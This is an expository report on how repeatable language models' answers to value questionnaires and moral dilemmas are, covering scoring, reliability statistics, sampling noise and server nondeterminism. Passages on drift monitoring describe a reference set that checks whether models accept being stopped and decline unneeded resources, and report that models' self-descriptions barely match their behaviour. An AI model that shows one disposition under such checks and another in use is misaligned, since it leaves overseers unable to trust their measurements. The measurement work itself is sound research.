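# Test-retest reliability of value questionnaires and moral dilemmas given to language models

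## Value questionnaires and moral dilemmas, and how a model is made to answer them

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when the same subject takes it twice. Psychologists check it before putting much trust in any single score. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, value questionnaires written for people. They publish the answers as a profile of the model's values, such as how much weight it gives to tradition or whether it would sacrifice one life to save five. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work and define a model's "values" as a systematic pattern in its answers, making no claim about an inner psychological state. Even by this definition, the profile is of little use if the pattern changes each time the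 questions are asked.

In this report, an instrument is a fixed set of questions with its instructions, answer format and scoring rule. An item is one question, statement or dilemma in the instrument, and a form is one wording and layout of an item. An administration is one complete run of an instrument on one model under stated settings.

### The instruments

Several of the questionnaires that researchers give to models come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021) describes values as goals that people need to survive, deal with one another and keep groups going. The values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. The original theory divided the circle into ten values, such as power, benevolence and tradition, and the refined theory divides it into 19. Schwartz's Portrait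 Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures these values indirectly. Each item describes a person, such as a woman who cares about having a good time (an item for hedonism), and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items.

The score for a value is the mean of its items. Since some people rate everything high, researchers usually then subtract the respondent's mean over the whole questionnaire. This step, called centring, gives the priority of each value relative to the others. GESIS, a German social-science institute, also recommends centring for the 21-item version. In that version, higher raw numbers mean less similarity to the respondent (6 means "not like me at all"), so the researcher should reverse them first.

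The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) divides moral judgement into five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half, respondents rate how relevant considerations are to right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, and in the other half they rate their agreement with statements. Each item is rated from 0 to 5, and each foundation has six items, giving it a score from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average about 20 on care and fairness and between 12 and 17 on the other three. Two further items, one about whether somebody was good at maths, are used only to detect inattentive respondents. The Moral Foundations Vignettes are a companion set of short scenes. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate each of 116 of these scenes from 0 (not at all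 wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one scene, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in the school play.

The World Values Survey is an opinion survey that interviewers conduct in many countries. One block of its 2017–2021 questionnaire asks respondents to rate 19 actions, such as dodging a fare on public transport, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). UC San Diego's online entry for the previous version of this block gives no scoring procedure, so a researcher who wants a single number has to decide how to combine the answers. The Political Compass is a website quiz about political attitudes, which overlap with values but are not the same. It has 62 propositions, for example that the rich pay too much tax. Visitors choose one of four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option, and the site converts the answers into a point on two axes, economic left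 to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

Dilemmas require a decision instead of a rating. In the best-known sacrificial dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a bystander into its path. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave models 20 established dilemmas, some sacrificial and others about omission, redistribution or assisted dying. For each dilemma, Huang decided in advance which option follows cost-benefit reasoning and which follows a moral rule. If a model picks the cost-benefit option with probability P, its score is 2P − 1, which is +1 if it always picks that option, −1 if it always follows the rule, and 0 if it picks each equally often.

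Forced choice between outcomes does without psychological scales altogether. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 possible states of the world. In one the model receives a pet parrot; in another AIs gain the legal right to own property. They showed models two at a time and asked which the model would prefer, "A" or "B". They put each pair in both orders, sampled repeatedly and pooled the counts into a probability. To turn these probabilities into scores, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one asking to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², following a normal distribution. The probability of choosing x over y is then

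P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If two means lie 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit all the observed choices, and the means serve as the model's value scale. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses forced choice for wrongdoing: the model sees two situations and returns the number of the morally worse one.

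### One item, from page to score

In the 57-item version of the PVQ, one of the three items for the value benevolence-caring describes a person for whom it is important to take care of people close to them. Researchers closely control how such items are presented to human respondents. Schwartz personally checks translations, and World Values Survey interviewers must read every question exactly as written and in the printed order. With a model, the researcher must decide anew how to present the items and has a choice at nearly every step.

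Researchers giving a model a questionnaire have to decide how to word the prompt and whether to send the items together or separately. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, asked six models to rate from 1 to 6 how much the person described in each of 57 items "is like you". They added "without elaborating on your reasoning" to the human instructions so that the models would return only numbers. They also chose the pronoun, using "him" in half the runs and "her" in the other half, and whether to send the items together or separately. If all the items go into one prompt, each answer becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next, whereas separate conversations keep the answers from influencing each other. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, sent the items one at a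 time to six fairly small models, because too few models had returned scorable answers when given the whole list.

A system prompt may come before the item. It is an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. Huang left it empty for all but the two Gemini models, which got one line specifying the answer format. Some researchers use the system prompt to give the model a persona, an instruction to answer as a described person.

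Researchers also choose how to number the response options. Rozen and colleagues number them 1 to 6, whereas Schwartz's own summary table prints anchors at 0, 4 and 6. Andersen and Dichas recode the moral foundations items from 0–5 to 1–6, which changes the range of a foundation score from 0–30 to 6–36. The mean care score of 26.7 in their Norwegian human sample therefore corresponds to 20.7 on the original scale, which is close to the American figure, although the two look far apart before conversion. The researcher also decides whether the low number means "not like me" or "very much like me".

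A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random. The temperature, T, controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that for the caring item the model gives "4" a probability of 10%, "5" 60% and "6" 30%. At temperature 1 the software draws from those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 2%, 78% and 20%. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, here "5", which is called greedy decoding. Huang used 1, and Rozen and colleagues ran everything at both 0 and 0.7. Sampling noise is the variation in answers to an identical prompt that comes from this random draw.

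Many current models can also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the operator can often shorten it or switch it off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats this setting as part of what is being tested, just like the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Kaplan allowed one model up to 8,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined, and asked again up to three times when it used them all without answering.

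The obvious way to read the model's answer is to search the text for a digit. Andersen and Dichas began this way, but one model wrote Norwegian prose and another mostly repeated a single digit. So they switched to token probabilities. They took the model's scores for the six digits at the answer position, rescaled them to probabilities that add up to one, and averaged the digits weighted by those probabilities. In the example above, that gives 0.1 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.2, where greedy decoding would have recorded 5 and a single draw at temperature 1 could have recorded 4, 5 or 6. This method can also mislead. Without the Norwegian word for "Answer:" at the end of the prompt, one model gave "1" the highest probability almost regardless of the item. If the model reasons first, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning it has just written, so one reading no longer captures the full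 spread of answers.

Companies do not always release these probabilities. Kirgis used them for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, but averaged ten separate queries for all the others, so the comparison between companies mixes two ways of measuring. In a third approach, the model answers in free text and a second model classifies the reply. Kaplan uses this approach, and Huang uses it in one part of the study.

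Some replies contain no usable answer. World Values Survey interviewers can record "don't know" or a refusal, but they never read these options aloud. A prompt that permits only a digit gives the model neither option. The researcher may drop a refusal, ask again or count it as a separate category, and each choice can give a different average. Huang recorded refusals separately and excluded two veterinary dilemmas from the main analysis because they triggered refusals from particular companies' models. Kaplan's stricter scoring counts a hedged reply against the model, just as it does a bad one, on questions about whether the model would seek resources beyond its task. Andersen and Dichas excluded models entirely if they failed the two attention items.

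The last step is to centre the score for each value by subtracting the mean over all items. Suppose the three caring items score 5.2, 5.6 and 5.4, a mean of 5.4, and the mean over all 57 items is 4.3. The centred score for benevolence-caring is then +1.1. For comparison, Rozen and colleagues give a human average of 0.79, from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Centring matters for retests because if the model later rates the other items higher, its caring score falls even when its answers to the caring items are unchanged.

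### A peculiar subject for a retest

Psychologists usually wait some weeks before retesting people, so that respondents don't just repeat the answers they remember. A model has no memory of its earlier answers unless the operator leaves the earlier conversation in the prompt or switches on a memory feature. Each of Huang's trials was a single request that included nothing from the other trials.

Researchers can question a model far more times than they could question a person. Huang made 1,353,104 model calls. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports on 144 scenarios paired in every possible way, giving 10,296 pairs, with ten queries for each pair, all in early December 2025. A saved copy of a model also does not age or have experiences between sessions. If a researcher runs the same copy twice under the same settings, the true change is exactly zero, which no psychologist can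 guarantee for a human respondent.

Most outsiders do not have their own copy of the model, however. They send questions over the internet to a model name, and Kaplan points out that companies update models without changing their names, so an apparent retest may be the first test of a different model. Huang therefore includes the serving date, model version and request settings in the system being measured. Ye and colleagues also warn that established questionnaires may be in the training data, in which case a model may reproduce a familiar pattern of answers.

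### Asking again to detect drift

These peculiarities matter for a simple proposal for monitoring models. An evaluator chooses a fixed set of items, called the reference set, and records the model's answers. After an update, or after some months, the evaluator gives the same items again and interprets a difference in the scores as drift, a change in the values the model expresses or acts on.

*Value Drifts* (2025) applies the idea during training. It takes its questions from a collection of 8,100 value-related prompts written by people in 75 countries, and follows how the probability of each stance on a topic such as immigration changes from one saved stage of training to the next. Kaplan's reference set is for models that are already trained and covers only three dispositions that matter for safety: whether a model declines resources it does not need, accepts being stopped, and refuses harmful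 requests. For each of the first two, Kaplan wrote 30 basic questions and had another model paraphrase each one six times, giving 180 prompts per disposition. The score is the percentage of answers in the category that Kaplan designated as aligned, and drift is the difference between two scores.

Kaplan rejects detecting drift by asking a model to describe itself, because the weights that may have changed also produce the description. This objection applies to the PVQ, which asks the model to rate how much a described person is "like you". The objection is weaker when profiles are compared over time than when a single profile is read alone, since even an inaccurate self-description can change when the weights change. It still means that a stable self-description is poor evidence of stable conduct.

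Subtracting one score from another cancels any error that is the same in both. Kaplan argues that blind spots in the model that classifies the answers therefore do no harm if they are the same before and after, unless the drift falls inside them. The same reasoning applies to wording, option order and the other choices above, provided their effects also stay constant. But an update can change how a model reacts to the layout of a question as well as what it values. If the centred caring score drops from 1.1 in March to 0.9 in June, the evaluator still has to find out how much of that 0.2 would have appeared without any change to the model, and how much comes from a new reaction to the form of the question.

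## What reliability means when the respondent is a language model

Suppose an evaluator gives the same model the same questionnaire on two mornings and gets a caring score of 1.1, then 0.9. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, treats each observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average a respondent would get by taking the same test endlessly under the same conditions. This average is hypothetical for a person, but a researcher can come close to measuring it for a saved copy of a model. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked each model every question 30 times. For seven of the models, Contreras could also calculate the expected scores directly from the token probabilities, and the 30-run averages correlated .999 with those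 calculated scores.

The "true" in "true score" only means repeatable. If one wording raises a model's rating by half a point every time, that half point is part of the true score as long as the researcher keeps the wording.

The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and are unrelated to true scores, so the variances add up. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences between respondents:

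reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Reliability runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Researchers cannot observe the true score T, so they estimate reliability by measuring the same respondents twice. If the errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large, the two sets of scores share only the true scores, and the correlation between the sets equals the reliability.

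### Three ways to measure twice

To measure test-retest reliability, a researcher gives the same instrument again later. For parallel-forms reliability, the researcher gives a second version that asks the same things in different words or with a different layout. For internal consistency, the researcher gives the instrument only once, treats all the items for one value as repeated measurements of it, and checks whether respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others.

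Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies all three to language models. A retest becomes a set of independent runs with the same prompt and settings. Parallel forms become prompts that have the same meaning but differ in details such as whether the options are numbered or lettered. Lin adds a check for stability across technical settings and model versions, which human testing does not need. However, an evaluator looking for drift can't simply count differences between versions as error, because they may be real drift.

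The usual summary of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If three items each have a variance of 1 and correlate .5 with one another, the variance of the total is 6, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = .75.

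Alpha also rises with the number of items, which makes it easy to misread. Contreras wrote 240 statements about how chatbots behave, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and had models rate from 1 to 5 how well each described them. Factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that respondents answer alike, reduced these to 100 statements in five scales: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The alphas of these scales run from .930 to .974. For human answers to the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports alphas of only .59 (humility) to .87 (concern for nature). But Contreras's scales have between 10 and 29 items each, and the human questionnaire has three per value. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k equally good measurements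 when one of them has reliability ρ:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Based on the published alphas, three-item versions of Contreras's scales would have alphas of roughly .71 to .81, well inside the human range. Even these estimates slightly overstate the models' internal consistency, because Contreras computed the alphas on averages over many runs.

A high alpha can also come from a habit of agreeing. Contreras gave the same models a standard human personality questionnaire. The extraversion statements that describe an outgoing person had an alpha of .93 on their own. Adding the reverse-scored statements, which describe a quiet person, lowered alpha to .17. Contreras links this drop to the models' tendency to agree with statements in either direction.

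When the same respondents have taken a test twice, the ordinary correlation has a drawback for anyone interested in drift: it doesn't change if every score moves by the same amount. If all models scored 0.3 higher in June than in March, the correlation would be just as high as if nothing had happened. One version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) counts such a shift as disagreement:

ICC = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(occasion) + Var(E))

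Here Var(occasion) is the variance of the average score across administrations. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 0.6 and the error SD is 0.2, the correlation between March and June is .90 with or without the shift, but the shift lowers the ICC from .90 to .81. Another common version of the ICC leaves out the occasion term, so readers need to know which version the researcher used to interpret a published ICC.

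### How repeatable people are

People's answers to value questionnaires are only moderately repeatable. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* reports retest correlations of .60 to .69 for the scale's four parts among 184 people who retook it after five weeks. It also cites earlier studies in which the average correlation was .65 for the Schwartz Value Survey, which is related to the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and .64 for Schwartz's ten basic values. Short personality questionnaires do as well or somewhat better, with retest correlations usually between .65 and .85 according to *Beyond Persona Prompting* (Milano and Marocco, 2026).

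With a correlation of .65, a person's score can still change a lot between tests. People who score one SD above the average the first time will, on average, score 0.65 SD above it the second time. If the scores follow a normal curve, 95% of these people will score between 0.8 SD below the average and 2.1 SD above it the second time.

These figures are only a rough guide for judging models, because real changes in people's priorities lower the correlation and remembered answers raise it, and neither affects a saved model. A correlation above .65 is therefore a low standard for a model to meet.

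### The same error, a different coefficient

Reliability is the ratio of true-score variance to total variance, so it depends on how much the respondents differ as well as on how noisy the instrument is. Suppose the error SD is 0.2 points for any one model. If an evaluator compares models from many companies, whose true scores have an SD of 0.6, the reliability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90, which most psychologists would call excellent. If the evaluator then uses the same instrument to follow successive versions of a single model, whose true scores have an SD of only 0.1, the reliability falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.20. An instrument that ranks different models well can therefore be too noisy to detect drift within one of them.

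In Contreras's data, two scales with about the same measurement error have different test-retest correlations because the models differ more on one scale than on the other. To measure stability, Contreras averaged each model's first 15 runs and its last 15 runs and correlated the two sets of averages across the 25 models. The correlation was .991 for responsiveness and .965 for deference. All the models reject a deferential description of themselves, and their deference scores have an SD of only 0.32 points, against 0.66 for responsiveness. Multiplying each scale's variance by one minus its correlation gives the error variance, and the error SD is about 0.06 points on both scales.

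The correlations between the two halves range from .965 to .994 across the five scales, but a single run would be less reliable. If each run's error is independent, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of one run between about .65 and .92. The real values may be higher, because some of the disagreement between the halves may come from something other than run-to-run error. For example, Contreras had to collect DeepSeek R1's answers from two providers' servers.

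Single answers are even less stable. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models the items from 45 human questionnaires, one item per request, at a temperature of 1. Three items, all from anxiety questionnaires, appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the 139 usable pairs and correlated at .55. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same response scale. When Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's standardised answers over all 35 items, the averages from the two sets of questionnaires correlated at .915.

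These results differ because they are based on different numbers of answers. The .55 comes from comparing single answers, the .915 from comparing averages of up to 35 answers, and Contreras's figures from comparing averages of 150 to 435, depending on the length of the scale. Averaging removes much of the noise, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. An evaluator learns very little from seeing one answer change between March and June, because about three in ten answers in the archive changed even when the prompt was the same.

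The percentage of matching answers and the correlation can also differ widely. Suppose 45 of 50 models answer "1" to an item both times, three answer "2" only the first time, and two answer "2" only the second time. Ninety per cent of the answers match, yet the correlation is about −.05, because the few differences between models are noise. For dilemmas, it also helps to report how often an answer crosses from one side to the other, such as from "permissible" to "wrong", because a shift from "wrong" to "very wrong" can be just as large on the rating scale without changing the verdict.

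To measure drift, it is more useful to report measurement error in scale points than a reliability coefficient. Researchers can use that error to calculate the standard error of a change in score, whereas a reliability coefficient is hard to use without knowing how much scores varied within the group it was calculated from.

### Splitting the error by source

Classical test theory combines all sources of error into a single term, E. Generalizability theory, developed by the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues, divides E by source. The researcher first decides what the scores are meant to distinguish, then lists the conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the wording of the prompt. A generalizability study estimates how much variance each condition contributes. A decision study then uses those estimates to calculate how many wordings and runs are needed for a reliable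 score.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method for a related problem, the grading of learners' English by language models. In the example, three models grade 120 written requests five times under each of four wordings of the instructions. The 7,200 ratings are simulated, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models. Agreement between repeated runs of one model with one wording was between .91 and .94. According to Kishore, most studies measure only this kind of agreement. When the wording and the choice of model were also counted as sources of error, the reliability of a single rating was .74. Running the same configuration five times raised it only to .78, while four ratings spread over two wordings and two models gave .88.

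When models answer a questionnaire, the roles change. The model, or the version of it, is now what the researcher wants to measure. The error comes from the forms (wordings and layouts) and from the runs. Suppose a model's average answer to an item varies from form to form with an SD of 0.3, and that the answer to any one form varies from run to run with an SD of 0.5. With F forms and R runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

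√(0.3²/F + 0.5²/(F × R))

An evaluator who can ask 100 questions could ask one form 100 times. The standard error is then √(0.09 + 0.0025), or 0.30. Asking 20 forms five times each also takes 100 questions but lowers the standard error to √(0.0045 + 0.0025), or 0.08. Repeating a single form more times cannot bring the standard error below 0.30, because every run shares the effect of that wording.

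Lin sensibly suggests that researchers could keep running an instrument until the 95% confidence interval of its average score is as narrow as, for example, ±0.2 on a five-point scale. With the sampling SD of 0.5 above, about 24 runs would be enough. But the interval would cover only the model's average score on that one form, which could easily differ by 0.3 from its average over all reasonable forms. Lin's workflow tests different wordings separately, so a researcher would miss this problem only by applying the stopping rule without the rest of the workflow.

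Whether form variance counts as error depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Kishore makes this point about models, noting that if three particular models are the whole grading panel, their peculiarities are part of what the panel measures. In the simulated example, reliability then rises from .93 to .98, but the result no longer applies to other models. An evaluator with a fixed reference set can likewise choose to claim only that the answers to its 20 forms have changed. Form effects that are the same for both versions then cancel, but a change in how the new version reacts to the forms does not. Generalizability theory treats that change as a separate component, the interaction between version and form, which the evaluator can estimate only by giving several forms to both versions.

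Estimating these components requires more wordings than researchers might expect. With four wordings, Kishore's 95% interval for the wording variance ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases, and asks two experts to confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. Paraphrases that change the question inflate the apparent error, while near-identical ones make the instrument look more robust than it is.

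### Whether a rerun is a retest

Researchers disagree about whether running a model again counts as "test-retest". Contreras treats the correlation between two sets of runs as equivalent to it, because the conversations are independent and share no memory, but calls this stability fundamentally different from the human kind, in which memory, mood and context add noise. Lin keeps the name but holds that, for a model without memory, repeated runs measure the random variation in its output rather than the stability of a trait over time.

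Milano and Marocco reject the name "test-retest reliability" for language models. They trained two small open models to answer as simulated people with given personality profiles, then gave each questionnaire twice to the same 500 profiles, changing only the random draw of the answers. Averaged over the five personality traits, the two sets of scores correlated between .63 and .69. That is close to the human retest figures, but they warn against treating the two as equivalent, because the human correlation reflects changes of mood, circumstances and sometimes character over several weeks, while the simulated one reflects a random number generator and depends on the temperature.

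Word choice matters when researchers compare models with people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, apply the term "test-retest stability" to both and conclude that models' personality scores fluctuate significantly more than people's. Contreras calls the stability of models near-perfect. Both conclusions can be right, because Contreras correlated 15-run averages across 25 very different models, while Wang and colleagues measured how much scores changed over repeated assessments.

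Classical test theory supports the name "test-retest" more than critics of the name suggest. The theory requires a second measurement while the true score is unchanged, and rerunning a saved model provides one. Milano and Marocco's objection still holds, because an immediate rerun lets in only one source of error. It is clearest to say which source a study has measured. Immediate reruns show "sampling noise", while "test-retest" suits a comparison across weeks, when changes to the company's servers or software can also affect the answers, provided that the model is the same.

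### Repeatable answers and valid ones

A model that always answers "3" is perfectly repeatable. If another model always answers "4", the reliability across the two is 1, the highest possible value, but the researcher may have learned nothing about either model's values. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what the researcher takes it to measure. Reliability can't establish validity, because any consistent influence on the answers counts as true variance. Kishore built such an influence into the simulated grades by making the models favour longer texts. The grades still agreed well with one another and with human grades, and none of the reliability figures revealed the bias. It showed only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human grades grew with text length.

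Plisiecki and colleagues found signs of a similar influence in real answers. Their 45 questionnaires cover subjects such as anxiety, religion and self-esteem, and include the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a Schwartz values questionnaire. Yet a single dimension accounts for 47.1% of the variance in the models' questionnaire scores, and 32 of the 45 scores correlate with it at more than .50 in absolute value. Three psychology students rated the content of 300 items. Statements about inner experience tended to relate to the dimension in one direction, and statements that make the respondent look good in the other. These two properties and four others the students rated explained 22.1% of the differences between items in how strongly and in which direction they relate to the dimension, so most of those differences remain unexplained. Still, a model's score on a values questionnaire may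 be stable partly because the model is consistently willing, or unwilling, to describe itself as having feelings.

The most direct test of validity is to compare models' self-reports with their behaviour. Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that could elicit the behaviours in the five scales, such as a request for restaurant tips that invites a firm opinion. Each model answered each request five times, producing 2,500 responses. A panel of three language models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

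Across the 25 models, the self-descriptions correlated on average only .09 with the human ratings (95% interval −.07 to .18). The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, but that interval also included zero, and self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12). For guardedness, the correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two SDs less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

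Noisy human ratings do not seem to be enough to explain such a result. The highest correlation one can expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The reliability of the human ratings was only .31 to .62, but that still allows correlations of .55 to .78, far above what Contreras found. The people and the panel of models also agreed fairly well (r = .51), so the models differ in ways that observers can see.

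Checking one model's answers only against ratings from other models can make a scale look more valid than human ratings would. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated .53 with the ratings from the panel of models but only .18 with those from people.

This carries over only partly to value questionnaires, since the scales describe conversational habits. The sample of 25 models is also small; Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50. The question format may partly explain the result too, because multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits ranked the models in an order unrelated to the one from the ratings. Finally, Contreras compared different models over a few weeks in spring 2026, so the study can't show whether a model that describes itself differently after an update has also changed its behavior.

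## Asking the identical question again, minutes or weeks later

The strictest retest sends a model exactly the same text a second time, so wording and question order cannot explain a different answer. The difference must come from the random sampling of words, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, or a change to the model or the service around it. Evaluators can calculate the effect of sampling in advance. Rounding usually matters less but is hard to remove, and people outside the company that runs the model often cannot see changes to the service.

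### How often chance alone changes an answer

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dilemma with probability p, independently on each run. Two runs differ if the first gives "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round. Each of these outcomes has probability p(1 − p), so

P(two runs differ) = 2p(1 − p)

If an evaluator asks the question n times, the share of "yes" answers estimates p, the probability that the model answers "yes", with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

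| Probability of "yes" | Chance that two runs differ | Standard error, 10 runs | Standard error, 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 50% | 15.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.80 | 32% | 12.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 6.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |

A model that says "yes" 95% of the time will give two different answers in almost one retest in ten. When an evaluator compares the share of "yes" answers in March with the share in June, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each share. For an evenly split item with ten runs on each occasion, it is 22 percentage points, so a move from five "yes" answers to seven is weak evidence of a change. Ten identical answers don't prove that the model always gives that answer. A model with a 25% chance of saying "no" will say "yes" ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

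On a rating scale, the chance that two runs match is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. The caring item in the earlier example had probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% for the answers 4, 5 and 6, so two runs would match only 46% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would raise this to 65% without changing the model's weights.

Noise varies greatly from model to model. When Huang asked models to rate the options in moral dilemmas several times at temperature 1, 40% of the prompts got the same rating every time. That share ranged from 9.5% to 78.5% across the 23 configurations (combinations of a model and a reasoning setting). In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered two survey questions in the role of each of 340 respondents, ten times per respondent. The intraclass correlation for a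 single run was .60 and .77 for GPT-5.4-mini, but between .97 and .98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. These models were playing other people, so the coefficients also reflect how much each model's answers differed between respondents. Still, an evaluator can't apply one model's noise estimate to another.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) may not remove this noise, and many current models don't allow it. Huang notes that the interfaces for reasoning models reject any temperature other than the default of 1. Lin warns that researchers who can set the temperature to 0 still need to run retests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why hosted models can give different answers at that setting.

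The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. A language model's rounding errors are far smaller, but it performs an enormous number of additions to produce an answer.

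Rounding would give the same result every time if the computer always added in the same order. But a server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and its low-level routines may add in a different order when the batch size changes. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so a model's answer to a moral dilemma can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's remark that this effect is not peculiar to GPUs, the graphics processors that run most models. A common theory was that the order varies because many calculations run in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls it incomplete. The routines can give identical results each time they receive inputs of the same shape.

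The output of a mixture-of-experts model can also depend on other users' requests. Each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks, or "experts". Because each expert has limited capacity, the choice of experts for one token can depend on the other text in the batch, according to *DiFR* (2025).

Rounding differences alter only the last digits of the token probabilities. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the chosen token when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering has thousands of opportunities for such a switch, compared with one for a model that answers with a single digit. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how small differences carry over from each step to the next. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that batch size, numerical precision and the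 number and type of GPUs all affect reasoning models' outputs and accuracy at temperature 0.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draw, does not solve this problem, because the seed controls only the sampling. Thinking Machines Lab released routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and developers of serving software have begun to adopt them. But *DiFR* points out that these routines guarantee identical results only if the hardware and software also stay the same, and companies often use several types of GPU. Researchers who run an open model on their own machine can meet that condition, but customers of a hosted model usually can't check whether the company does.

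*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the problem more broadly as a shift in token probabilities, which can also affect answers at higher temperatures. But for a short answer at temperature 1, a change in the last digits of a probability should be negligible compared with the randomness of sampling.

Even perfectly repeatable answers at temperature 0 would not show how strongly a model favors them. The model answers "yes" every time whether it gives "yes" a probability of 52% or 99%. If an update lowers the probability from 52% to 48%, the recorded answer changes, but a drop from 99% to 60% leaves it the same. Sampling repeatedly at temperature 1, or reading the token probabilities directly, would show that the first shift is small and the second is large.

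Retests can also overstate reliability. Lin warns that some services store their responses and send the same one again when they receive an identical request, which would make any model look perfectly reliable. Lin suggests switching this feature off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt, although the identifier means the prompts are no longer strictly identical. Providers also store processed prompts to save computing time, but this is harmless because the model still generates a new answer.

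It is unclear how much numerical differences matter for value questions. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by up to 15% between runs, but that figure may not apply to value questions because they have no correct answers.

### The same judgments for thirty days

Vasilyev's own experiment tracked political judgments over minutes, days and weeks. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev gave the same two sets of questions to five chatbot configurations through their consumer chat windows. The configurations were Mistral's Vibe in its "Think" mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

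One prompt listed 40 actions of US presidents from Barack Obama to Donald Trump's second term, such as the Affordable Care Act and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The chatbots had to score each action's net effect on the flourishing of the US population over 50 years, from −5 to +5. A score of +5 or −5 meant an effect of about 250,000 lives or more, a permanent change of about 2% in national income, or a change to a core institution. The other prompt listed 15 hypothetical reforms, such as abolishing the electoral college, to be scored from 1 to 5. The prompt about presidential actions included an instruction to rely on evidence and not on political judgment, so those scores are estimates of consequences more than statements of values. But the format resembles a value questionnaire, with a fixed list of items and a numerical scale.

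Vasilyev ran each prompt twice in a row every day, each time in a new temporary chat. The order of the items changed daily but was the same for both runs. If a chatbot refused or broke the format, Vasilyev ran the prompt again, so the data leave out that kind of instability. The experiment produced 12,000 scores for actions and 4,500 for reforms.

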